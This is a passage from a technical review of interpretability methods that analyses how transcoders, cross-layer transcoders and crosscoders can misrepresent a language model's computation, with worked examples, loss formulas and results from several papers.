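
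A better test of compensation would put a single clean-input transcoder into the otherwise original network. It would read the kind of input it was trained on, so unfamiliar input couldn't affect the result, and there would be no earlier errors to correct. If it had learned to compensate, it would add an unnecessary correction, like the stand-in in the two-layer example that overshoots by 4.4%. Bushnaq and colleagues ran this single-layer test and describe the separately trained transcoders as the most robust. That is consistent with compensation, though a transcoder could also do badly alone for other reasons, such as an error that the output loss allowed because later layers hid it during training.

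The formula for the best late stand-in suggests a more specific check. On real activations, a compensating transcoder should depart from its MLP by roughly the error term of the earlier ones:

$$s(h_1) - m(h_1) \approx \varepsilon$$

Researchers can compute both the departure and the earlier error as vectors for any token, without further training. If the departure consistently points in the same direction as the earlier error across tokens, the transcoder is compensating. If it is large but unrelated to that error, the transcoder has some other fault. A second control would add random vectors of the same length as the earlier errors to a transcoder's input. If the transcoder is compensating, it should handle the real errors much better than the random ones, because it has learned what the real ones look like. Loss figures can't provide either kind of evidence because they don't measure direction.

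### Features that change with the seed

If the output loss allows several ways to divide the work, training runs with different random seeds may settle on different ones. Bushnaq and colleagues measured this with five seeds per method. For each feature in one run, they found the feature in another run with the most similar direction, then averaged the similarity scores. A score of 1 means every feature reappeared exactly. Randomly initialized parts in a related test scored about 0.13.

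| Transcoder | Trained on activations at each layer | Trained on the final output |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer | 0.61 | 0.35 |

Output training made the features much less repeatable for both kinds of transcoder. The per-layer transcoders in the right-hand column dropped from 0.81 to 0.44. Each trained alone, with no other transcoders to compensate for, so the drop must come from the output loss itself. This agrees with the earlier finding that pure end-to-end SAEs in GPT-2 learned different features from each seed.

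The output-trained CLTs trained together on clean inputs, so compensation could have played a part. Any such effect is hard to see in these numbers, because both kinds of transcoder kept a little over half of their original score. CLTs also scored lower than per-layer transcoders when they trained on activations, where they have no incentive to correct each other through the output.

The high scores for local training also call for some caution, since features that merely describe the dataset can recur from seed to seed too. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give agreement between seeds, because a network might have many faithful decompositions. Their method scored around 0.5, well below transcoders trained on activations. Low repeatability is still a practical problem for anyone presenting one run's features as *the* parts of the network.

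### How far the result reaches

The three-protocol experiment covers a single four-layer network, in which 39 million of the 67 million parameters only translate between tokens and vectors. The results could change in either direction with scale. In a deeper network, a late transcoder would have many more errors to correct, but those errors would have passed through more layers and might be harder to predict.

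The limited evidence from larger models concerns the errors and whether a trained correction can reduce them. In Llama 3.1 8B, Chen and colleagues found that inserting five SAEs pushed the loss to almost 10, worse than ignoring the context and guessing from word frequencies. So the error is large in a network of this size too, and their small adapters corrected much of it. But the adapters changed the network rather than the SAEs, so the experiment doesn't show that sparse transcoders in such a network would learn to do the same.

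Bushnaq and colleagues also have an interest in the outcome, because their paper introduces a rival to transcoders that breaks up the network's weights instead of its activations. The best transcoders beat this method when each was tested the way it had trained. With 16 active features, for instance, clean-input transcoders raised the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for the rival. The researchers explain the gap by saying that a faithful method should be expected to score worse. They may be right, but this explanation counts a worse score in their method's favor, so it needs evidence beyond the scores.

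They credit the rival method's stability under all three protocols partly to training with many random combinations of parts switched off, including some that resemble each protocol. By the same reasoning, training transcoders under all three protocols might have made them more stable too, and a comparison with those transcoders would be fairer.

The results also don't transfer directly to the CLTs behind published attribution graphs, such as the one for the Dallas question. In the two-layer example, those CLTs correspond to the row with the coefficient of 0.5, where training doesn't reward a layer for compensating for another's errors. The experiment suggests that changing how those CLTs are trained to get a better spliced-in loss is risky, especially if the replacement is then tested only in the setting it was trained for.

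## Cross-layer transcoders that skip intermediate steps

Even when training does not push a CLT's layers to correct each other's errors, the CLT can be unfaithful because it shares features across layers. A feature that reads the first layer can write directly to the output of the tenth, and the training loss is the same whether or not the network's result depended on the layers in between.

### The loss

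A CLT has an encoder at every layer. Ameisen and colleagues compute the feature activations at layer $\ell$ from the residual stream $x^{\ell}$:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big)$$

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The CLT adds up what these features write to get the predicted MLP outputs $\hat{y}^{\ell}$, and training minimizes

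$$L = \sum_{\ell} \big\|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

The first sum is the reconstruction error against the real outputs $y^{\ell}$. The second is the sparsity penalty, with $\lambda$ setting its strength and $c$ its scale. A feature has a separate output vector for each layer it writes to, and $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is the concatenation of these vectors. An inactive feature adds nothing to the penalty. The tanh function rises almost linearly at first and then levels off at 1, so no feature can add more than $\lambda$ to the penalty on a single token.

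This loss does not depend on how the network computed $y^{\ell}$. If two CLTs predict the same outputs, the one with the lower penalty has the lower loss, even if the other copies the network's steps.

### Why share features at all

Per-layer transcoders often relearn the same concept in successive layers. One likely reason is that the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer, roughly exponentially in many models, and each layer rescales the stream before reading it. A contribution of fixed size therefore becomes a smaller share of what each later layer reads, so the network has to keep reinforcing information that later layers use.

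Several layers can also compute one feature together, as if they were a single large MLP. Researchers call this cross-layer superposition. A transcoder trained on only one of those layers captures only part of the feature.

In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) wanted to start a multi-layer model from the features of SAEs they had already trained on single layers, but features from different layers were often copies that stood for more or less the same concept. They had to go through the layers in order and skip later features that closely resembled one they had already chosen.

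One CLT feature can replace a chain of copies, which makes graphs smaller and less fragile. If a per-layer transcoder is missing the feature for one link in a chain, tracing the chain backwards stops there.

Paths are much shorter in the CLT's graph. For an example prompt about capital cities, Ameisen and colleagues report an average path from the prompt to the output of 2.3 steps in the CLT's graph and 3.7 in the per-layer graph. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a path of length 7 made up entirely of Copenhagen features, all of which the CLT merges into features at layer 1.

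If the network only repeats "Copenhagen" from layer to layer, merging the copies loses very little. But in the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, and the two groups then keep strengthening each other. The CLT graph doesn't show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the network does work this way, the CLT is unfaithful here.

The same merging can therefore remove a harmless repetition or a real step. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange, Goldstein and colleagues suggest a way to tell them apart. If two layers write in the same direction, the second may just be amplifying the first. If a later layer reads what an earlier one wrote and writes in a largely perpendicular direction, it has computed something new. They also suggest testing this causally by stopping the later layer from reading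 the earlier one's output. A feature that both layers build independently should remain, while a result that depends on the earlier layer's output should disappear. By this standard, the Copenhagen chain seems reasonable to merge, but the step from Copenhagen to Denmark probably isn't.

### How much of the score comes from shorter paths

*The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at five organizations, reports that CLTs also get better replacement scores than per-layer transcoders on GPT-2, even with about the same number of parameters. However, it describes the per-layer results as not dramatically worse.

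Because the replacement score shrinks with every step in a path, the path lengths allow a rough estimate of how much of this advantage comes from having fewer steps. Raising the completeness scores from Anthropic's telephone-interview example to the power of the path length gives

$$0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60, \qquad 0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$$

The reported replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37, close to the estimates. If the per-layer graph had the CLT's path length but kept its own completeness, its estimated score would be $0.78^{2.3} \approx 0.56$. Shorter paths alone would account for about four-fifths of the estimated gap between the two graphs.

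This calculation is rough because the path lengths and the scores appear to come from graphs for different prompts, and because it treats every path as having the average length. Still, it suggests that the CLT's individual steps are hardly better explained than the per-layer transcoder's.

The calculation gives a different result for *Cross-Layer TopK*, which compares CLTs with each other on Qwen3-8B-Base. Choosing the active features from all layers at once, instead of choosing ten at each layer, raised the average replacement score from 0.577 to 0.617 and completeness from 0.894 to 0.902. These figures imply that path length fell only from about 4.9 to 4.7, so most of the gain in replacement score seems to come from smaller errors at each step.

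*CLT-Forge* reports that training directly on the replacement score gave unstable, noisy results, but it doesn't report whether the transcoders learned shorter paths.

Training on the output can even lower the replacement score. Lindsey and colleagues put per-layer transcoders with skip connections into GPT-2 all at once, without error nodes, and finetuned them on both the network's predictions and the reconstruction error. The KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20 and the reconstruction error barely changed, but the replacement score dropped from 0.723 to 0.705. This would be expected if the transcoders had learned to compensate for each other, since error nodes have to undo such corrections in a local replacement model. But the drop is small and could have other causes.

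### A network with two known steps

Lange, Goldstein and colleagues built a small network by hand so that they would know its real steps. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of two inputs is true. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first MLP has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

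If $a$ and $b$ differ, either $e$ or $f$ is 1. If they are equal, both are 0. The neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. The second MLP has a single neuron, which reads these four results:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

| $a, b, c, d$ | $e, f, g, h$ | $i$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, −1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Every value has its own direction in the residual stream, so there is no superposition. The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure toward sparsity, it reconstructed both MLP outputs perfectly without ever activating a second-layer feature. Per-layer transcoders also reconstructed both outputs perfectly, but their second layer read $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ and activated only when the answer was true, as in the real network.

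The CLT learned a lookup table with eight working features, all in the first layer. Four of them each detect one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and write both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four detect that one of the XORs is false and cancel the values that don't apply.

It's easy to write down a feature of the first kind. The expression

$$\text{ReLU}(a - b - c + d - 3)$$

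is 1 for the input in the first row of the table and 0 for the other 15. When it is active, it can write 1 to $e$ and $h$ in the first MLP's output and 1 to $i$ in the second's. Every output is correct, but $i$ no longer depends on $e$ or $h$. Suppose someone sets $e$ to 0 after the first layer. In the network, $i$ falls from 1 to 0. In the replacement it stays at 1, because the first-layer feature has already determined it. An attribution graph would show the inputs causing the answer directly, with no error node to suggest that anything was missing.

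Such a table uses fewer active features than a faithful copy of the network. The faithful copy has one active feature for each XOR that is true, which is 1 on average, and a feature for $i$ that is active on a quarter of the inputs, so it averages 1.25 active features per input. A table of 12 first-layer features, one for each input where at least one XOR is true, averages only 0.75. Per-layer transcoders could also use this table for the first layer, but they would still need the feature for $i$, which brings their average to 1.0. The further reduction from 1.0 to 0.75 is possible only because features can write across layers.

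The trained CLT didn't learn this minimal table. It had about two active features per input, partly because the researchers standardized the targets. Standardizing turns a zero output into a negative number, which the CLT also has to produce.

In this example the CLT replaces one general feature with four narrow ones. The loss doesn't penalize this, because at most one of the four is active at a time and inactive features add nothing to the loss. But narrow features use up the dictionary. Three XORs instead of two would give eight true cases to recognize, ten would give 1,024, and twenty would give more than a million. Lange and colleagues concede that lookup tables may not be feasible for the richer computations in a language model, in which case a CLT would have to learn the intermediate steps.

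Ameisen and colleagues describe a related limit. A feature applies a threshold to a sum of its inputs, so if it is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for either 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. So no single feature can compute "the sum is 5" directly from a pair of digits. A CLT can still skip the general step by using a lookup feature for each pair of digits.

Some researchers care about unfaithfulness only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. The shortcut in the 12-feature table does lead to one. Take $a = 2$, $b = -1$ and $c = d = 1$, which is outside the training data because $a$ isn't 1 or −1. The network computes $e = 2$, so $i = 1$. None of the four features that can write to $i$ gets above zero, so the table gives $i = 0$, while the faithful copy gives $i = 1$. The trained CLT's own table might fail on different inputs.

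### The price of writing to many layers

In a real CLT, the penalty depends on the length of a feature's output vectors as well as its activation. Lange and colleagues argue that this still makes it cheap to write to many layers. Suppose a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of $N$ layers. Joined end to end, these vectors have length

$$\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2 + \dots + 1^2} = \sqrt{N}$$

while $N$ separate features, each writing to one layer, have a total length of $N$. For nine layers, the shared feature costs 3 and the separate features cost 9. With a method like TopK, which fixes the number of active features and has no such penalty, the difference is greater still, because the shared feature takes up one place and the separate ones take up nine.

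The obvious fix is to add up the lengths of a feature's output vectors instead of joining them first. A feature writing to nine layers would then get a penalty of 9, the same as nine features writing to one layer each. Lange and colleagues considered this the most promising change to try first. Jakob Hansen tried it in a small experiment while training CLTs for the Qwen 3 models, and saw little difference in how L0 varied across layers. The change also made the output vectors more uneven in length, so the constant $c$ was harder to set.

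The tanh in the penalty may explain some of this. The figures of 3 and 9 hold only while tanh is nearly linear. The table gives the penalty for nine layers, in units of $\lambda$, when every feature has an activation of 1.

| $c$ | One shared feature, vectors joined | One shared feature, lengths added | Nine separate features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 4.16 |
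| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 8.68 |

At $c = 0.05$, adding the lengths removes nearly all of the shared feature's advantage. At $c = 0.5$, it raises the shared feature's penalty only from 0.91 to 1.00, because tanh can't exceed 1, and nine separate features still incur more than four times that penalty. At $c = 2$, it makes no difference. So adding the lengths can work only if most features are in the range where tanh hasn't leveled off. Applying tanh separately at each layer and summing the results would avoid the problem, because a feature writing to nine layers would then incur the same penalty as nine separate features at every value of $c$.

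However, a penalty like that would also discourage merging true copies. A feature that replaces nine near-identical ones would get the same penalty as a feature that skips eight steps, so no penalty based only on the output vectors' lengths can discourage one without discouraging the other.

### Signs of skipping in language models

If a CLT incurs little penalty for writing to later layers, it should use more features in early layers. Lange and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer and an average of 12 to 15 of them active. The first layer had many more active features than later ones, often over three times as many. They also trained per-layer transcoders under matched conditions, with the losses of all layers added together, and these had a similar number of active features (L0) at every layer. The uneven pattern therefore comes from the cross-layer connections,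 not simply from some layers having more complicated activations.

But L0 could also fall with depth in a perfectly faithful CLT. A concept that persists through all 12 layers of GPT-2 takes up 12 active features in per-layer transcoders, one at each layer, but a CLT can represent it with a single feature at the layer where it first appears. A falling L0 therefore shows that the CLT is sharing features across layers, as designed, but not whether the features it merged were copies of one concept or separate steps of a computation.

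The pattern also looks different in a larger network. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, the CLT could distribute an average of ten active features per layer across the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base. Layer 16 got the most, with 14.4, and the last layer got only 0.9. A JumpReLU CLT peaked at the same layer. In the middle of the network, layers that were harder to reconstruct got more features. The first few layers got more than their difficulty would suggest, for example 13.8 at layer 3. Citing Lange and colleagues, the paper explains that early features can write to all later layers with little extra penalty.

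The last nine layers of Qwen3 fit the argument better. The CLT removed most of their features, yet their unexplained variance was at most 2.2 percentage points higher than with a CLT that kept ten features at every layer. Features that read earlier layers can evidently predict almost everything the late features contributed. The late MLPs may only be strengthening results that already exist, or the CLT may have bypassed their computation. The error is equally low in both cases.

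Lange and colleagues also measured which layers attribution graphs depend on in Gemma-2-2B. They added up the positive contributions to the top prediction, starting from the first layer. With per-layer transcoders from Gemma Scope, the total grew steadily with depth. With a CLT trained by Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, nearly all of it came from layers 0 and 1. The researchers give the number of prompts as 60 in the text but 45 in the figure.

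This difference is striking for a 26-layer network, but it's weaker evidence than the GPT-2 comparison because different teams trained the two sets of transcoders with different methods. The measure also assigns a feature's whole contribution to the layer where it reads, so a layer-0 feature that writes mostly at layer 20 counts entirely toward layer 0. Merging true copies of a feature would therefore also shift the total toward the early layers, though it's hard to believe that almost everything Gemma computes after layer 1 is a copy of something it already had.

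### Two explanations of a software license

To see whether this affects the conclusions people draw, Lange and colleagues compared graphs for a single prompt. The prompt came from the MIT license, a short text attached to much open-source software, which includes the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". They gave Gemma-2-2B the text up to and including "and/or" and examined how it predicts "sell".

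In the per-layer graph, two groups of late features combine to produce the answer. One promotes any form of "sell", including "sold", "selling" and "sale". The other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes present-tense verbs in general, such as "build" and "install". Together they raise the probability of "sell" to nearly 100%. On this account, the network uses its ordinary grammar processing and adds a small correction from memory.

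The CLT graph also has a feature that promotes "sell" and another that is active on every comma in this list. But these connect mostly to features in layers 0 and 1 that identify single tokens or are active nearly all the time. The researchers could not find a counterpart to the present-tense group. Someone with only this graph would conclude that the network had memorized the license and was looking up the next word.

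The researchers then tested whether the present-tense features are real. They had a language model write 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without such lists. The features were active in the expected places in 11 of the first group and none of the second. Reversing the features, at 0.7 times their normal strength, made Gemma predict "selling" instead of "sell". The researchers also made up a license with a similar list of verbs. The same features were active there, and reversing them also shifted the predictions toward forms such as "publishing" and "printing".

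The invented license is the most useful part of the test because Gemma can't have memorized it. These features clearly affect the verb's form in new text, so a CLT feature specific to the MIT license shouldn't have absorbed them. They are also active on the real license, where changing them changes the answer, so the CLT's account is at least incomplete.

Being able to change the tense of the network's output doesn't make the per-layer account correct. Pushing the activations in a direction that represents verb tense will probably do that even if the network gets the word "sell" mainly from memory. The features also missed 9 of the 20 lists. Lange and colleagues accept that Gemma might use a shallow lookup here, in which case the cross-layer transcoder would be right and the per-layer transcoders would show intermediate steps that the network doesn't use.

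There are three reasons to take this possibility seriously. First, the MIT license is the kind of repeated text that could give per-layer transcoders datapoint features like those Olah found in his toy model. Second, language models take shortcuts themselves. Lindsey and colleagues traced the Dallas question in Gemma-2-2B and found both a path through "Texas" and paths that went straight from Dallas to Austin. Third, in perturbation tests by Ameisen and colleagues, CLTs and per-layer transcoders matched the original network's responses about equally well, which would be surprising if CLTs often skipped important steps.

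Another objection is that this CLT failed to learn one feature. Every sparse model misses some, and a larger CLT or one with a different random seed might have found it. Lange replied that the omission is expected because the loss rewards a CLT for doing without intermediate features. One example isn't enough to decide between these explanations. It would be much more informative to repeat the comparison with many general features and check whether CLTs miss those in the middle and late layers more often than those in the early layers.

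A different task provides some independent evidence that CLTs lean toward narrow rules. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* used a CLT to study how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. The CLT's mechanism differed from the one researchers had worked out by hand in 2023. For example, one CLT feature is active only when the starting year ends in a number close to 11, and it promotes larger numbers. Lindsey and colleagues attribute this narrowness to how sparse transcoders generally represent computation, so it may have little to do with sharing features across layers.

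### Limiting how far features can write

Besides changing the penalty, Lange and colleagues suggest letting each feature write only to the next few layers. A shortcut over twenty layers would then require a chain of features, leaving at least some intermediate points in the graph. The limit would also save a lot of computation. In an 80-layer network, a CLT has 3,240 pairs of reading and writing layers, and a limit of five layers would cut this to about 400. Lindsey and colleagues list the same restriction among their open questions, as a way to reduce the computation CLTs need.

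A limit like this wouldn't fix the Boolean network, where the shortcut covers only two layers. It would also split up features that persist across the whole network, bringing back some of the long chains that CLTs were meant to remove. The limit makes most sense if long jumps cause the worst errors, as Lange and colleagues suspect from the cases they have looked at.

They also consider penalizing large differences in L0 between layers, but warn that this could force a CLT to invent features for layers that do very little. *Cross-Layer TopK* tested a related constraint, though to compare training methods rather than to prevent shortcuts. The CLT limited to ten active features at every layer left 27.6% of the variance unexplained, against 27.1% for the one that could distribute them freely across layers. The limit made reconstruction only slightly worse, but nobody has shown that it makes a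 CLT more faithful. Even with a fixed number of active features at each layer, an early feature can write the result of a later step, while the later layer uses its features for something else.

Lange and colleagues' most direct proposal is an extra loss that rewards features whose activations correlate with those of real neurons at the same layer. In the Boolean network, this would favor a second-layer feature that is active whenever $i$ is, even though the outputs are already perfect without it. In a language model with superposition, it's less clear which correlations to reward. The researchers haven't tested this loss or the limit on how far features can write.

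## Crosscoders and other dictionaries trained together

CLTs developed out of crosscoders, which also share features between layers but usually only describe activations. A crosscoder that only describes activations doesn't replace any part of the network, so it can't bypass a step in the network's computation. Joint training can still misrepresent which layers a feature depends on, or which of two models it belongs to.

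### One set of features for several layers or models

Written out, a crosscoder's feature activations $f$ and its reconstruction of each layer are

$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{l} W_{\text{enc}}^{l}\, a^{l} + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^{l} = W_{\text{dec}}^{l}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}^{l}$$

Here $a^{l}$ is the real activation at layer $l$. To compare two models, researchers let $l$ stand for the model instead of the layer. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) compares snapshots of one model from different points in its training. With $\lambda$ as the strength of the sparsity penalty, the loss that Lindsey and colleagues use is

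$$L = \sum_{l} \|a^{l} - \hat{a}^{l}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_{l} \|W_{\text{dec},i}^{l}\|$$

The penalty sums the lengths of a feature's output vectors, the change Lange and colleagues later suggested for CLTs. Lindsey and colleagues chose it because it lets them compare the loss with that of separate SAEs and helps reveal features specific to one layer or model.

This basic version is "acausal" because each feature reads every layer, including later ones, so it can't describe a computation in order. Suppose someone draws an arrow from a "Texas" feature to an "Austin" feature to show that the first influences the second. If the "Texas" feature partly reads late layers where "Austin" is already present, some of the influence runs from "Austin" to "Texas" instead.

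In a "weakly causal" crosscoder, each feature reads one layer and reconstructs that layer and all later ones. A "strictly causal" crosscoder predicts only what later parts of the network compute from the layer it reads, as a CLT does with MLP outputs. In an 18-layer model, weakly causal crosscoders needed three to four times as many features to perform as well as acausal ones, which don't follow the network's order. Lindsey and colleagues also warned that the causal relationships in even a causal crosscoder probably differ from those in the network.

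### Where a feature writes and where it reads

The length of a feature's output vector at each layer seems to indicate where the feature exists in the network. In the 18-layer model, most features peaked at one layer and faded on either side, often so gradually that they were still strong in most layers. Several layers might build such a feature together, but Lindsey and colleagues pointed out that one layer might produce it and the next merely amplify it.

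Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, compared where features write with where they read. They trained crosscoders on eight consecutive middle layers in each of four language models, the largest of which was Gemma 2 2B. They gave every feature two scores:

$$c_i^{\text{norm}} = \frac{\sum_l \|W_{\text{dec},i}^{l}\|}{\max_l \|W_{\text{dec},i}^{l}\|}, \qquad c_i^{\text{func}} = \frac{\sum_l S_i^{l}}{\max_l S_i^{l}}$$

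$S_i^{l}$ is the average fraction by which the feature's activation changes when the researchers set layer $l$'s input to the crosscoder to zero. Both scores run from 1, when everything depends on one layer, to 8, when all the layers count equally. For example, a feature might have output vectors of equal length at all eight layers but get its activation of 8 from just two of them, 6 from one and 2 from the other. Its norm coherence is 8. Setting each of those two inputs to zero in turn changes the activation by 75% and 25%, so its functional coherence is 1 / 0.75, or about 1.33.

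Real crosscoders showed the same mismatch. In Pythia-410M, a small language model, norm coherence averaged more than 7 and functional coherence about 2.

Demou and colleagues attribute this to two properties of the crosscoder. It has separate weights for each layer, and its loss computes each layer's error separately and then sums them, so nothing ties a feature's weights at one layer to its weights at the next. The loss also doesn't penalize a feature for depending on one layer alone.

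Low functional coherence isn't necessarily a fault, though. If a concept stays in the residual stream through all eight layers, the crosscoder has to write it at all eight but may need to read only one to detect it. Both scores would then be correct, but the long output vectors wouldn't be evidence that eight layers compute the feature together. Activation scale may also contribute to low coherence. Lindsey and colleagues rescaled each layer's activations to give all layers about equal weight. Demou and colleagues list no such step, and without it the layers with the largest activations could dominate what a feature reads.

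Their alternative, the fmxcoder, makes two changes. It builds the weights for all layers from shared parts. In the simpler of two versions, the weight from entry $j$ of layer $l$'s activation to feature $i$ is

$$E_{j,i,l} = \sum_{r=1}^{R} W_{jr}\, U_{ir}\, V_{lr}$$

Each of the $R$ terms combines a direction in the activations ($W$), a weight for every feature ($U$) and a pattern over the layers ($V$). All features share the same $R$ patterns, so a feature's weights at different layers can no longer vary independently. The version used for the main results also lets a layer pattern act differently for different features. The other change, masking, zeroes each layer's input with 5% probability at each token during training, but the crosscoder must still reconstruct every layer. A feature that reads only one layer fails whenever that layer is masked.

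The table gives results for Pythia-410M. The last column shows how well the best single feature identifies a category of text, such as a language or news topic. Scores are averaged over six tasks, and a perfect score is 100.

| Method | Functional coherence | Reconstruction error | Classification score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | Not applicable | 0.03 | 65.0 |
| Standard crosscoder | About 2 | 0.05 | 47.4 |
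| Shared parts only | About 2 | 0.03 | 74.3 |
| Shared parts and masking | About 4 | 0.03 | 68.1 |

Masking a standard crosscoder left its functional coherence at about 2, so only the combination had an effect. Demou and colleagues also had a language model judge whether the inputs that activate each feature share a meaning. In Gemma 2 2B, the number of features that met this test rose from 405 to 3,319 out of 16,384. One feature with a functional coherence of 6.9 responded to US states and cities, and another with a score of 1.0 responded to digits.

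These improvements are large, but the table suggests that most of them don't come from greater dependence on many layers. Building the weights from shared parts produced the gains in reconstruction and classification without raising functional coherence. Masking then raised coherence but lowered the classification score by 5 to 9 points across the four models. The count of meaningful features compares the standard crosscoder only with the version with both changes, so it can't separate their effects.

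Masking also trains the crosscoder on almost exactly what functional coherence measures, since both set one layer's input to zero. A feature could learn to read the same information from several layers as a backup, and it would score well even if the network never combines those layers. The higher score shows that the training worked, much as a low spliced-in loss does for an end-to-end SAE, but it is weak evidence that the features now match how the network builds its concepts.

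### Features that seem to belong to one model

Researchers also use crosscoders to find what fine-tuning changed in a model. Lindsey and colleagues trained one with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it came from. The features fell into three clear groups based on the lengths of their output vectors: shared, specific to the base model and specific to the fine-tuned model. Each model had between four and five thousand features of its own, most of them hard to interpret. In a later update, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report that such features tend to be active on many inputs and to mix unrelated meanings.

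Many crosscoder features that look specific to one model may not be. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways the sparsity penalty can make a concept shared by both models look exclusive to one. The paper calls a feature "chat-only" if its output vector for the base model is close to zero compared with the one for the chat model.

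They call one of these artifacts complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes 1 to the chat model's activation and 0.3 to the base model's. With a penalty of 0.8 per unit written, the crosscoder chooses the amounts $c$ and $b$ that minimize

$$(1 - c)^2 + (0.3 - b)^2 + 0.8\,(c + b)$$

The best choice is $c = 0.6$ and $b = 0$. The feature now looks chat-only, although the base model has the concept at almost a third of the chat model's strength. The missing 0.3 ends up in the base model's error term. If the penalty used the length of the two vectors joined end to end, as in a CLT, the best choice would be about $c = 0.62$ and $b = 0.19$, which keeps the original ratio. So a penalty that adds up the two lengths can erase a weak but real contribution.

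The other artifact, latent decoupling, arises because the penalty is the same for one shared feature as for two separate ones. If a concept has strength 1 in both models, a shared feature has a penalty of 0.8 × (1 + 1) = 1.6. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature with the same directions have a penalty of 0.8 each, for the same total of 1.6. The reconstructions are identical too. When the concept is active in partly different contexts in the two models, the pair can even save space in the dictionary, because representing the shared contexts and each model's own contexts separately would take three features.

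To detect both artifacts, Minder and colleagues test how well a supposedly chat-only feature explains the base model. They find the multiple of the feature that best fits the base model's activations $h^{\text{base}}$, do the same for the chat model, and take the ratio:

$$\beta^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_x \big\|\beta\, f(x)\, d^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x)\big\|^2, \qquad \nu = \frac{\beta^{\text{base}}}{\beta^{\text{chat}}}$$

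where $d^{\text{chat}}$ is the feature's output vector for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means that the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. They then repeat the test on two parts of the activations. If the feature explains what the crosscoder failed to reconstruct in the base model, shrinkage is to blame. If it explains the reconstruction, other features are already representing the concept there, which indicates decoupling. In the shrinkage example, the ratio for the unreconstructed part would be 0.3, above the cutoff of 0.2.

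Minder and colleagues applied this test to a crosscoder for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Most of its 3,176 chat-only features failed. They also found 109 pairs in which a chat-only and a base-only feature pointed in nearly the same direction. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features were active mainly in different contexts, so some pairs may reflect a real difference in how the two models use the same concept.

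In a new crosscoder trained with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of tokens, most of the chat-only features passed the test and the near-identical pairs disappeared. Like TopK, BatchTopK doesn't penalize the length of output vectors, so it doesn't push weak ones to zero. It also favors one shared feature over a separate pair.

A further experiment tested whether these features affect behavior. The researchers added chat features to the base model's activations, ran them through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal predictions. Near the start of an answer, adding all the features reduced this divergence by 78% for both crosscoders. The crosscoders therefore captured about the same amount of the difference between the models, but they assigned it to different features. With BatchTopK, the half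 of the top 3,176 features ranked as most chat-specific by vector length reduced the divergence by 50%, and the other half reduced it by 6%. With the original penalty, the half ranked as most chat-specific did no better than the other.

Even so, both dictionaries left out much of the difference. Over whole answers, all the features together closed 59% of the gap, and swapping in the chat model's error term closed slightly more.

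BatchTopK is also biased, but toward shared features. A feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in both models is chosen over one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model, because its total reduction is 1.2. BatchTopK may therefore miss real differences between the models, whereas the older penalty produced false ones. Minder and colleagues tried choosing the active features separately for each model. This produced more chat-only features but also more decoupling, and the number that passed the test did not increase.

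Two newer methods try to counteract this bias. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserve some features for each model and don't let them help reconstruct the other model's activations. In an artificial dataset with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this crosscoder found more of the exclusive concepts than a standard one but generally produced more false positives. The researchers accept the extra false positives because they consider missing a dangerous difference worse than checking a false one. When they compared the open models Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, they found a Llama feature for American exceptionalism and several Qwen features for pro-China narratives.

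A reserved feature has no output vector for the other model, even if that model has the concept, so the length of the output vector is no longer evidence that the other model lacks it. As an independent check, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a linear map between the two models' activations and tested whether a feature, once translated, changed the other model's behavior in the same way. The reserved features were harder to transfer than the most exclusive-looking features of a standard crosscoder.

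Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, deal with fine-tuning that changes very little, which a reconstruction loss can almost ignore. They add a loss on the difference between the two models' activations, $a$ and $b$:

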